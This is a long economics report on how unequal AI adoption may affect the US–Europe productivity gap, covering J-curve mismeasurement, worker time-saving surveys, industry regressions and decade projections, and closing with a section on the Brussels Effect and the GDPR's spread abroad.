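$$\Delta \ln A_{measured} - \Delta \ln A_{true} \approx s_H\,\Delta \ln H - s_Z\,\Delta \ln Z$$

Here $Z$ is unrecorded investment, such as redesigning work, and $H$ is the stock of know-how that it builds. The weight $s_Z$ is the value of the investment as a share of output, and $s_H$ is the share of output that the know-how earns.

Suppose unrecorded investment is worth 2% of output and grows 50% a year, while the know-how earns 0.5% of output and grows 40% a year. Measured TFP growth is then too low by 0.8 percentage points a year. Later, the investment might be worth 5% of output but grow only 2% a year, while the know-how earns 6% and grows 10%. Measured TFP growth is then too high by 0.5 points a year. Over time, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, forming a J-shaped curve.

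Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a company with an extra dollar of computers is worth several dollars more on the stock market, they attribute the excess to the training, software and new processes that came with the computers. On this basis, American TFP was 11.3% higher than in the official figures at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017, according to the working-paper version. But high share prices can also reflect market power or misplaced optimism, which this method would count as hidden investment.

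If American firms are now reorganising around AI more than European ones, official figures understate American growth by more than European growth. The gap could then be widening faster than the statistics show, and some of the later acceleration in measured American growth would be a delayed return on today's reorganisation.

### Dips inside factories

Reorganising also causes losses. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, before most factories could use generative AI. Plants that used AI one standard deviation more had TFP about 1.3% lower than otherwise similar plants. For firms on the margin of adopting AI, a method designed to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44%, which the researchers do not consider typical. Stocks of unfinished goods rose and plants cut jobs,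 which suggests that production was disrupted.

Early AI users that survived went on to grow faster on average, and young firms did best. About half of the TFP loss at older plants was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well. A European manufacturer that cannot cut staff cheaply might face a longer dip in productivity, though the study covers only the United States.

Some American firms may be past the low point of the J-curve. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measure AI investment by how many people with AI skills a firm employs. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years but not in the previous decade. The gains came mainly from jobs that build up lasting knowledge of how the firm works. The link may not be causal, since well-run firms may both invest more and grow faster, but its timing fits a J-curve.

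### Will AI need more reorganisation than computers did?

Sadun thinks AI will probably spread and pay off the way computers did. But a firm that bought a payroll system knew what it was for, while AI can do one task well and fail at a very similar one, so firms have to experiment to find where it helps. Experts may also resist the changes AI brings.

She adds that reorganising carries fixed costs, so a firm cannot always keep its adjustment costs low by changing a little each year, as economists often assume. A hospital cannot move one tenth of the authority to read scans from its radiologists to an AI system and expect one tenth of the benefit. It has to settle the dispute over that authority once, and it does nothing until the gain is worth the disruption.

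Suppose that the lasting gain from reorganising rises by €500,000 every year as AI improves. A firm where the disruption would cost €1 million reorganises after two years, and one where it would cost €3 million waits six. Sadun concludes that such delays would be longer, and differences between countries larger, than standard models predict.

Rapid progress in AI could shorten the delay. If the gain starts at €500,000 and doubles every year, the first firm moves after one year and the second after about two and a half. But the second firm loses more each year it waits, because it misses a larger gain. Sadun's argument is a forecast from theory, and nobody has yet measured these costs across countries.

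*Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, supports her point about finding uses. It reports an experiment on 515 fast-growing start-ups. The researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised production around AI. The start-ups given this information found 44% more uses for AI than the rest and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, with most of the revenue gain among the most successful tenth. Their demand for staff was no higher, and their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower.

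The result is also encouraging for laggards, because what the start-ups lacked was information, which is cheap to supply. An established insurer would probably gain less from the same advice, though, because unlike a start-up it has long-serving underwriters to persuade.

### The cost of checking

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that computers made it quicker to calculate and to find information that was already reliable, such as an article held in a library. AI writes new text and code that can be plausible but wrong, so someone has to check it. The time spent checking, which he calls a "verification tax", has to be subtracted from the time AI saves in drafting.

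Frey cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, with the largest gains for novices. The support work was standardised and easy to judge. By contrast, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI in a trial from early 2025. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date.

Newer evidence suggests that the bottleneck has moved to later stages of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers. Those who adopted every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more finished versions. People still had to review the code, combine it and decide what to release.

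The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the relationship for a single stage would be

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is AI's output, $H$ is human effort and $Y$ is the finished product. If all three start at 1, doubling $X$ raises $Y$ by 21%. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

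A cap of this kind would hold back both America and Europe, limiting the gap between them until one region loosens the cap. Firms can loosen it by redesigning how they review work, which again depends on management. Europe may have an advantage where checking requires craft knowledge, since German technicians and master craftspeople already use AI heavily.

### What do agents change?

AI agents, which carry out whole tasks using a company's files and software, could make up for weak organisation. A small firm without an IT department could ask an agent to connect its till to its stock records, a job that a retailer in 1998 needed consultants to do. Agents can also check some of each other's work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that people are giving agents larger jobs. In the first half of 2026, there was a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual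 users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

The same data suggest that organisation has so far become more valuable. In June 2026, the Codex agent produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's own staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for users at other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. All three groups could use similar models, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to context, such as access to the right files, managers' expectations and a way of reviewing the results.

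OpenAI's staff are an extreme case because they build the technology and can use as much of it as they like. Generating more text also doesn't mean they get proportionally more work done. The median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025, but almost certainly did not do 13 times as much legal work.

If agents depend this much on the employer, firms would again lead AI adoption, because workers can open a chatbot on their own but only the firm can give an agent access to its customer records. European workers' easy access to chatbots would then matter less as use shifts towards agents.

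New firms can avoid the problem by organising themselves around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms* compares American start-ups built on AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI firms were 25% smaller, and their shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15% lower, yet investors valued them about as highly as the others. According to Stripe, the United States has roughly five times as many companies selling AI applications as Europe, so it also has more firms with no old organisation to change.

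## How large a productivity gap could unequal use of AI produce?

Unequal use of AI makes one region richer than another only if AI raises its users' output. So far the gain per user seems modest, and the best direct evidence suggests that AI has widened the productivity gap between the United States and Europe by about 1% of output per hour. How large the gap becomes depends more on how much each user gains, and on whether Americans and Europeans gain equally, than on how many more Americans use AI.

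### Users times gain per user

To a first approximation, AI raises a region's productivity by the share of workers who use it times the average gain per user. The gap that it opens between the United States and Europe is the difference between the two products:

$$G = a_{US}\,g_{US} - a_{EU}\,g_{EU}$$

If a share $a$ of a region's workers use AI and it raises each user's output per hour by $g$ percent, the region's output per hour rises by $a \times g$ percent. For example, if 40% of workers use AI and each produces 10% more per hour, the region's output per hour rises by 4%. In a region where 30% use it with the same gain, the rise is 3%, so the gap is one percentage point. The formula leaves out income from making AI and any benefit to people who do not use it.

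$G$ is a gap in the level of productivity at one moment, so it can close again. Suppose that the share of users in a leading region rises from 10% to 70% in ten years, and that each user becomes 10% more productive. The table shows how far three other regions fall behind, in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

| Year | Users in the leading region | Gap if the other region is two years late | Gap if it always has half as many users | Gap if it has as many users but each gains 6% |
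|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 70% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 70% | 0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The late region loses about an eighth of one year's output over the decade and then catches up. The other two regions stay behind permanently. For the first four years, about as long as generative AI has been on general sale, the late region's figures are identical to those of the region that will stop at half the leader's use, so nobody could tell which one will catch up.

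### What workers say they save

Bick and colleagues asked people who had used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Across the seven countries, 22% of users answered less than one hour, 21% one hour, 40% two or three hours, and 17% four hours or more. The researchers counted the lowest answer as zero and anything above four hours as five, so they probably understate the savings.

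American AI users saved 6.1% of their working hours on average. Since 37.1% of American workers had used AI that week, the average saving across all workers was 0.371 × 6.1, or 2.3%. In the six European countries it was 1.4%, ranging from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in Britain. The gap is therefore 0.9 percentage points, which is worth less than a dollar of output per hour, compared with a total difference of 21 dollars per hour between the United States and the euro area in 2025.

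Most of the 0.9-point gap comes from the difference in the share of workers who use AI. The saving averaged over all workers is 2.3 times as high in the United States as in France, but among users alone the national averages only range from 4.8% to 6.1%. By their own estimates, Europeans who use AI save nearly as much as Americans who do.

People may misjudge how much time AI saves them, so Bick and colleagues compared the survey answers with eight experimental and similar studies. Gains in those studies ranged from 5% for taxi drivers with AI route recommendations to 96% for radiologists with a diagnostic tool, and averaged 31%. Workers in the survey reported saving 0.6 hours for every hour they spent using AI, which is within that range but about double the average. The reported savings may be higher because people at work choose the tasks where AI helps them most, while researchers assign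 the tasks in experiments.

The gain can also depend on the user's judgement. In a field experiment in Kenya that the same paper cites, an AI adviser raised revenue by 15% among entrepreneurs who were already doing well and lowered it by 10% among those who were doing badly. The two groups got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Two regions that use AI equally could therefore gain different amounts, although the survey shows little sign of this yet.

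Saving time with AI raises measured productivity only if workers produce more or record fewer hours. An accountant who finishes early and goes for a walk, but records the same hours, does not raise it. The survey question also misses improvements in quality, which would make the gains larger. Checking AI's work takes time too. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) cites a study by the software company Workday in which checking used up 37–40% of the time saved. Respondents who answered the question as Bick and colleagues phrased it should already have subtracted this time. If none of them did, the gap shrinks to just over half a point.

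Either way, the gap is small compared with the one that opened in the computer era. A gap of 0.9 points over the roughly three years between ChatGPT's release and the surveys is 0.3 points a year. From 1995 to 2006, American productivity grew 0.8 points a year faster than the EU-15's, which added up to about 9 points.

### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

If the savings are real, they should eventually show up in the productivity of industries that use AI heavily. Bick and colleagues looked for this in ten industries across 29 European countries (the EU-27, Norway and Serbia) with the regression

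$$\Delta \ln y_{ci} = \beta\,A_{ci} + \mu_c + \lambda_i + \varepsilon_{ci}$$

where $\Delta \ln y_{ci}$ is the yearly growth of output per worker in industry $i$ of country $c$, and $A_{ci}$ is the share of its firms that used AI in 2025. The terms $\mu_c$ and $\lambda_i$ are controls for country and industry, and $\varepsilon_{ci}$ is what remains unexplained. The estimate of $\beta$ therefore rests on unusual cases. If Danish retailers use more AI than one would expect from Danish firms in general and from retailers in general, did their productivity also grow faster than one would expect?

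The researchers ran the regression for two recent periods and, as a placebo test, for 2015–19, before generative AI existed. AI use in 2025 cannot have raised productivity in 2017, so a strong link in 2015–19 would mean that heavy users were already growing fast. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real link.

| Period | Main estimate of β | p-value | Estimates without outliers, utilities or both |
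|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 (placebo) | 0.025 | 0.48 | 0.010 to 0.022 |
| 2019–24 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.048 to 0.074 |
| 2022–24 | 0.259 | 0.014 | 0.108 to 0.146 |

An estimate of 0.1 means that 10 percentage points more AI use went with 1 point more productivity growth a year. The placebo estimate is close to zero, as expected. The estimates for 2022–24 are statistically significant in every version and imply that 10 points more AI use went with 2.2 to 5.2 points more growth over the two years. The link for 2019–24 is weaker and loses significance when the researchers exclude utilities, whose output is very volatile.

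For the United States, they had to use a cruder method. They compared industries by the share of workers, not firms, who use AI, and subtracted each industry's 2015–19 growth trend. Industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher had 3.7 points more growth in output per worker, relative to trend, between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, and 2.9 points more since late 2022. The share of workers using AI is 11 points higher in the United States than in the six European countries, so they multiplied these figures by 1.1. This gives an American gain over Europe of 4.1 points since 2019, or 3.2 points since 2022.

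The second figure comes to more than a point a year, faster than the divergence of the computer era.

### How much of this is AI?

Bick and colleagues stress that the regressions do not show cause and effect. The placebo test makes it unlikely that heavy users of AI have always had faster productivity growth, but it can't rule out other causes that began after 2019. For example, industries with many office workers moved to remote work and bought a lot of cloud software during the pandemic, and the same industries took up AI. Heavy users also differed somewhat from other industries before then. When the researchers replaced productivity with employment in the European regression, they found that industries with high AI use in 2025 had faster employment growth in 2015–19, although this link disappears when outliers or utilities are excluded.

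The longer window also starts too early. Of the 3.7 points of extra American growth since 2019, 0.8 had appeared by the end of 2022, only a month after ChatGPT's release, so generative AI did not produce that part.

Productivity differences between industries need not add up to a difference between countries. Suppose consultancies raise output per worker by 4%, partly by hiring the best analysts away from manufacturers, where output per worker falls by 2%. The regression would show a difference of 6 points, but if the two industries are the same size, the economy has gained only 1%. The regression can also understate the gain, because manufacturers may get better advice from consultants who use AI, and it misses gains that the two industries share.

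The American estimate of 4.1 points rests on only 18 industries, which Bick and colleagues report in their conference slides. Given the correlation of 0.49 between AI use and growth in that sample, the margin of error runs from about zero to eight points.

The estimate is too large, which is a bigger problem than its imprecision. If 10 more AI users in every hundred workers raise an industry's output per worker by 2.9%, each of those users must be producing 29% more, but users report saving only about 6% of their hours. With 43% of American workers using AI, the same relationship implies that AI has raised output per worker by about 12% since 2022, yet output per hour in American business rose by only about 7.5% in total from 2023 to 2025. Most of the 3.2 points must therefore come from other things that AI-using industries have in common, and the 0.9 points from the worker survey is the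 better guide to the gap so far.

In the computer era, TFP gains followed ICT use in the United States but not in Europe. In the regressions for AI, productivity has grown faster in AI-using industries on both sides, and by similar amounts. The European and American figures measure AI use differently, so the similarity may be partly coincidental. But users on both sides also report similar savings. Together, these findings suggest that Europe's disadvantage so far comes from using AI less, rather than from gaining less when people use it.

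### What happens to European firms that adopt it

Evidence on individual firms also points to much smaller gains than the industry regressions imply. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, uses survey answers and company accounts for more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. It estimates that adopting AI raises a European firm's output per worker by 4%.

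Because well-run firms are more likely to adopt AI, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate of similar American firms. A textile maker in Porto cannot have influenced adoption by American textile makers, so the prediction reflects how useful AI is to that type of firm, not how well the individual firm is managed. The method fails if the types of firm that adopted AI in America were becoming more productive for some other reason.

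The gain came from more capital per worker, and employment did not fall. It was concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and investment in software, data and training made it larger. The concentration in larger firms is bad for Europe in the long run, because so many Europeans work in small firms.

If 34% of American firms and 20% of European firms use AI for any purpose, as projected, the 4% gain implies a productivity gap of 0.04 × 14, or about 0.6 points. If the European Investment Bank's survey is right that the rates are equal, the gap is zero. The calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and that American firms also gain 4%, but the 0.6-point gap is close to the estimate based on workers' time savings.

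Hazan reports that more than 80% of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia saw no change in sales per employee over three years, although most of their firms had adopted AI. An average gain of one or two per cent would be hard to notice among ordinary fluctuations in sales.

Colajanni also finds higher labour productivity where more firms use AI. Among AI technologies, the link is strongest for image recognition and process automation, and among business functions, for marketing and sales. The worker survey mostly leaves out image recognition, such as cameras that spot faulty parts. If image recognition matters as much as this link suggests, counting chatbot users understates how much AI contributes in a manufacturing country like Germany.

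### Projections for the next decade

Forecasters use an extended version of the same formula. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues multiply the gain on a task that AI can help with, which they put at 30%, by the share of such tasks and the share of firms that use AI systematically. If AI can help with 40% of tasks and half of firms use it systematically, productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 6%, over the decade.

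These OECD economists assume that AI adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and they consider three speeds: slow like electricity, fast like mobile phones, or in between like computers and the internet. They project that by 2034 AI would reach 30–60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, but 15–50% in France, Italy and Japan. Finance, professional services and other industries highly exposed to AI make up about a quarter of the American economy, compared with 15% in Italy, Japan and Germany. AI would add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2–0.8 points in Italy and Japan.

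Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio, whose work Hazan summarises, estimate a wider gap. They expect AI to add up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, because Europe has a smaller ICT sector, invests less and reorganises more slowly.

| Source | United States, points a year | Europe, points a year | Gap a year | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
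| Filippucci and colleagues, slow adoption | 0.4 | 0.2 (Italy) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, fast adoption | 1.3 | 0.8 (Italy) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Bontadini and co-authors | up to 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7 |

Only the last of these comes close to the computer era's 0.8 points a year. Italy is also near the bottom of the European range, so the OECD economists' figures for Europe as a whole would probably imply a smaller gap than the table does. Part of the gap they estimate would exist even if firms everywhere were equally keen to use AI, because a country with fewer banks and consultancies has fewer tasks that a language model can do.

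Forecasts from different studies cannot simply be subtracted from one another, because they rest on different assumptions about AI. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that AI would raise productivity in the United States by about 0.7% in ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI (20%), the share of those that would be profitable to automate (23%) and the savings in costs (15%). The IMF economists Misch and colleagues used his method to forecast a gain of 1.1% for Europe in five years. Their figure is higher almost entirely because they assumed more capable AI, and the same assumption would raise the American figure too. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also used Acemoglu's framework and, with other assumptions, got up to ten times his result.

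All of these projections may be too low, because their estimates of which tasks AI can do are mostly based on the language models of 2023. The OECD economists' most generous case adds software built on top of those models. Today's models can do far more, and if the gain per user doubles everywhere while the shares of users stay the same, the productivity gap doubles too.

The gap between rich and poor countries could be larger than the transatlantic one. In the IMF economists' preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains 2% in five years, more than four times as much as Romania, because it has higher wages and more banking. The poorer half of Europe would then catch up with the richer half more slowly than before. In *The Global Impact of AI*, another IMF paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in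 low-income countries, and that better preparation in the poorer countries is unlikely to close the whole gap. A Bank for International Settlements paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, reaches a similar conclusion for the short run, because emerging economies have weaker digital infrastructure and fewer of the knowledge industries that gain most.

### What the latest productivity figures show

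US nonfarm business productivity was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Over the same year, euro area GDP grew by 1.3% and hours worked by 0.5%, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026), so output per hour rose by about 0.8%. Productivity growth in the whole EU was 1.1%, up from 0.8% in the previous quarter, according to The Brussels Times' *EU productivity growth accelerates as Estonia leads with sharpest gains in years* (2026).

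Productivity thus grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster in the United States than in the euro area. The difference averaged 1.2 points from 1995 to 2025 on much the same data, so Europe is still falling behind, but hardly faster than before AI. If AI were widening the productivity gap by more than a point a year, as the regressions since 2022 imply, everything else that used to widen it would have to have stopped doing so. An effect of 0.3 points a year would be too small to see, because American productivity growth alone varied between 2.1% and 2.9% in 2023–25.

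Some comparisons make the recent gap look larger. Hung Tran's Atlantic Council article compares EU growth of 0.4% a year since 2019 with American growth of 2.4% a year in the past two years, but only the European period includes the pandemic and the jump in energy prices. Single quarters can also mislead. American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate reported in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but by 2.1% over the full year.

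American productivity was about 1.9 points above its 2015–19 trend two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, according to researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis whom Hazan cites. The 2.3% of hours that American workers report saving with AI would be enough to explain the whole gain, which is consistent with an effect of AI but leaves no room for any other cause. Frey is more sceptical. He cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively, and by that measure productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. Neither figure settles whether AI has accelerated American productivity, partly because firms that are reorganising around AI may look less productive than they are until the changes produce results.

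### Three scenarios for 2035

At today's gain of about 6% per user, even a lasting difference of 10 percentage points in the share of users would reduce Europe's output by only 0.6%. A large gap would require a much larger gain per user, which the scenarios below assume. Their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Scenario | United States: users × gain | Europe: users × gain | Gap, points |
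|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 37% × 6.1% = 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 |
| Catch-up | 70% × 20% = 14% | 70% × 20% = 14% | 0 |
| Repeat | 70% × 20% = 14% | 60% × 10% = 6% | 8 |
| Wider gap | 80% × 35% = 28% | 60% × 20% = 12% | 16 |

In the catch-up scenario, Europe is just late in adopting AI. AI comes built into the software that firms already have, employers who ignored it in 2026 encourage it by 2030, and European users continue to gain about as much as American ones. The productivity gap widens for a few years and then closes. A rise in the share of working hours that Europeans spend using AI would support this scenario. That share was 5.2% in the United States in early 2026 and less than a third of that in Germany, France and Italy. If those countries are two or three years behind, they should reach 5.2% by 2028 or 2029. A rise in the share of people who have ever tried AI at work would be much weaker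 evidence, because the gap in that measure was always smaller.

In the repeat scenario, nearly as many Europeans as Americans use AI, but they use it to do old jobs a little faster while American firms reorganise. The American gain is about 1.3 points a year from now on, the same as in the OECD economists' fast case. Europe still becomes 6% more productive but falls another 8 points behind, about as much as it lost between 1995 and 2004. The divergence would appear in the industry accounts before it appeared in surveys of AI use. In America, productivity would grow faster in services that use AI, such as finance, trade and consulting, while in Europe the link between AI use and productivity growth would fade. That link is now about equally strong in both regions, so the main evidence for this scenario is still missing.

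The gap would be wider than the computer era's only if the gain per user kept rising, so that the level Europe had to reach rose too. This could happen if agents take over whole tasks and only reorganised firms can give them the access they need, or if AI speeds up research mainly in the companies that make it. The American gain in the table is nearly 3 points a year, about twice the highest projection above. In that case, American users should soon report saving far more than 6% of their hours, while Europeans report little change. American productivity should also grow by more than 3% a year, the pace of the late 1990s, for several years in a row, while the euro area stays near 1%.

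## How did Europe write rules for the digital economy while its productivity lagged?

In 1995, when output per hour in the EU-15 came closest to the American level, the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive, a law on how organisations may use personal information. European productivity then fell behind, yet governments around the world copied the directive and, later, the GDPR, which replaced it in 2018. A region can therefore shape the rules for computers without leading in their use.

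### Five conditions for exporting rules

Anu Bradford, the law professor who doubts that digital regulation caused Europe's lag, calls this kind of influence the Brussels Effect. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that European rules spread without treaties or other governments' consent because companies that want European customers have to follow them. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her later book, sets out five conditions a jurisdiction has to meet for its rules to spread this way.

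For companies to follow its rules worldwide, Europe needs a market so large that few of them can afford to stay away. It also needs officials with the expertise and power to regulate, and politicians willing to make stricter rules than other countries do. The rules must apply to something that cannot leave. A bank can move capital away from a strict financial law, but a company that sells to people in Spain cannot move its customers. Lastly, companies must find it costly to run one version of their business for Europe and another for everyone else. Global mergers are the extreme case, because two companies cannot merge everywhere except in Europe.

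According to Bradford, the EU is willing to regulate because it has little money to spend, which makes rules its main way of influencing the economy, and because common rules help join its members' markets into one. Bradford does not list technological leadership among the reasons. For a long time, the EU's influence abroad was mostly a by-product of its rules.

The conditions bear on two separate decisions by a company. It stays in Europe if $P > C$, where $P$ is its yearly profit from European customers before the cost of complying and $C$ is that cost. Having built a compliant version, it applies the European rules worldwide if

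$$cN < F + R$$

where $c$ is the yearly cost of treating one customer outside Europe the same way, $N$ is the number of such customers, $F$ is the cost of running separate versions, and $R$ is what a reputation for high standards is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photo-sharing service earns €50 million a year in Europe and would spend €5 million on complying. It stays. It has 20 million users elsewhere, and European treatment would cost €0.10 for each of them, or €2 million. If separate versions cost €3 million, the service applies the European rules to everyone, even if it gains nothing in reputation. With 200 million users elsewhere, it would save money by keeping Europe separate.

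Bradford uses "de facto Brussels Effect" for companies following European rules worldwide and "de jure Brussels Effect" for other governments adopting similar laws. Companies that already comply may lobby for such laws at home, but governments also have their own reasons to adopt them, such as the convenience of a detailed text that already exists in many languages.

### What companies did in 2018

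The GDPR covers organisations in the EU wherever their users are, and organisations elsewhere that target or monitor people in the EU. It does not cover an American website's dealings with Americans. Even so, Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere in the spring of 2018, and Microsoft (2018) extended the law's core rights to all consumer customers worldwide.

Facebook also kept the GDPR from applying to most of its users. People outside the United States and Canada had contracts with Facebook Ireland, so the law would have protected almost 1.9 billion of them. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach* reported that the company moved 1.5 billion of these users, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, away from the Irish company. According to Gizmodo, Facebook replied that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, but those users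 could not have enforced that promise under European law.

A company can withdraw such a promise. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

Other companies treated Europe separately from the start. Amazon rewrote the privacy policies on its European sites but not on its American one. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, did much the same. Pinterest gave all users the same policy but limited some of the rights in it to Europeans.

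### Laws modelled on Europe's

Governments outside Europe were copying European data law long before the GDPR. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a 2012 study of 33 data protection laws from outside Europe. The study checked each law for ten features that were in the EU's 1995 directive but not in earlier OECD and Council of Europe texts, so their presence suggested that the EU was the source. Nineteen laws had at least seven of the features, and thirteen had at least nine.

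Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. Since then, an average of 3.3 countries a year have passed one, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. Simpson's later *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* finds data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, home to about 80% of the world's people. Both totals include Europe's own laws and older laws that the GDPR did not influence, so they measure the spread of data protection better than the spread of the European version.

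CEPA, a Washington think tank, traces how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has influenced laws elsewhere. Brazilian legislators cited it as a model for their 2018 law. Kenya followed it explicitly in 2019, and Sri Lanka did so in 2022. California passed its own privacy law in 2018, although the United States still has no national one. China's 2021 law resembles the GDPR but does not directly address privacy, which Chinese law treats as a separate matter.

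Many of these governments wanted to keep data flowing to and from Europe. The EU lets personal data move freely only to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and Japan and South Korea both revised their laws and obtained that judgement. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that countries adopt European rules to gain market access, without considering local conditions or giving the people affected a say. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, questions the common view that the EU polices privacy alone through market power. The adequacy system partly supports both arguments, because a government has to seek the judgement but is at a disadvantage without it.

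Some of the laws copied from Europe mostly have little practical effect. Egypt passed a law in 2020 but had no regulator to apply it. Indonesia's 2022 law called for a supervisory body, which the country introduced only after mid-2025. Zambia's law has no effective fines, and India's exempts much of what the government does.

### How far did practice change abroad?

Studies of privacy policies disagree about how many companies extended European protection to other users. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, compared the policies of 150 popular American websites with nine GDPR requirements. In October 2018, 52 of the sites met most of these requirements for European users, but only 10 did for Americans. The title refers to the belief that carmakers sell cars built to California's emission rules across America because making two versions would cost too much. In a ProMarket summary,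 Frankenreiter concludes that Google and Facebook were outliers and that treating users differently by location is generally not very costly.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that 75% of the firms they studied used the same policy on their American and European websites, which they consider consistent with differentiation being costly. The results conflict less than they seem to, because one text can give two groups of users different rights, as Pinterest's policy does, and Davis acknowledges that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR.

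They disagree more about motive. NYU Law's *Catching Spills* found that, among the 177 firms, having a physical office in the EU was the strongest predictor of European-style protection for Americans. It suggests that European colleagues and in-house lawyers may persuade the American side that the law matters. If so, the effect depends on people inside the firm as well as on the cost of separate versions. Reputation may have mattered too. Facebook announced its worldwide changes a month after the press revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

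Privacy policies record what companies promise, so other researchers have measured what websites do. Opening a web page usually makes the browser contact other companies' servers, for advertising or visitor statistics, and each contact can pass on data about the visitor. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. The table shows the immediate fall in the number of outside domains that sites contacted.

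| Website's owner | Website's audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Fall in outside domains | Fall in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The last row shows a pure Brussels Effect, since the law required nothing of these sites. The effect was small and temporary, and by November 2018 the sites were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Firms outside Europe were unsure at first whether the GDPR covered them, so some of the fall may have been due to caution that wore off.

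In the most recent measurements, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026, *Global Web, Local Privacy?*) opened the same 525 globally popular sites through servers in ten countries. The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when the visitor appeared to be in Germany or Spain than in the eight countries outside the EU. Five of those eight, including Brazil and India, also require sites to obtain consent before tracking people, but enforcement there is much weaker. By March 2026, European regulators had issued 833 fines, totaling €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis.

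Some European practice does reach users outside Europe, since 28% of the 525 sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. The researchers call this a moderate Brussels Effect but think the law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects Europeans from practices that continue elsewhere.

### Who set everyday practice?

American advertising companies largely established the practices that the GDPR restricts. Peukert and colleagues measured concentration in the advertising companies' market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. The index was 951 before the GDPR, and Google accounted for all but 70 points of it, which implies that Google had about 30% of the market. After the law took effect, every supplier lost business, but Google lost proportionally less, so its market share rose.

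Changes to American products could also have effects where European law did not apply. In September and October 2018, Apple's Safari browser and Firefox began blocking tracking cookies. At about the same time, the number of outside domains that set cookies fell in all four groups of websites, including the group to which the GDPR did not apply. Peukert and colleagues suggest the browser changes as a possible explanation. If they are right, the changes reduced the number of these domains for visitors outside Europe, which the GDPR had done for only a few months.

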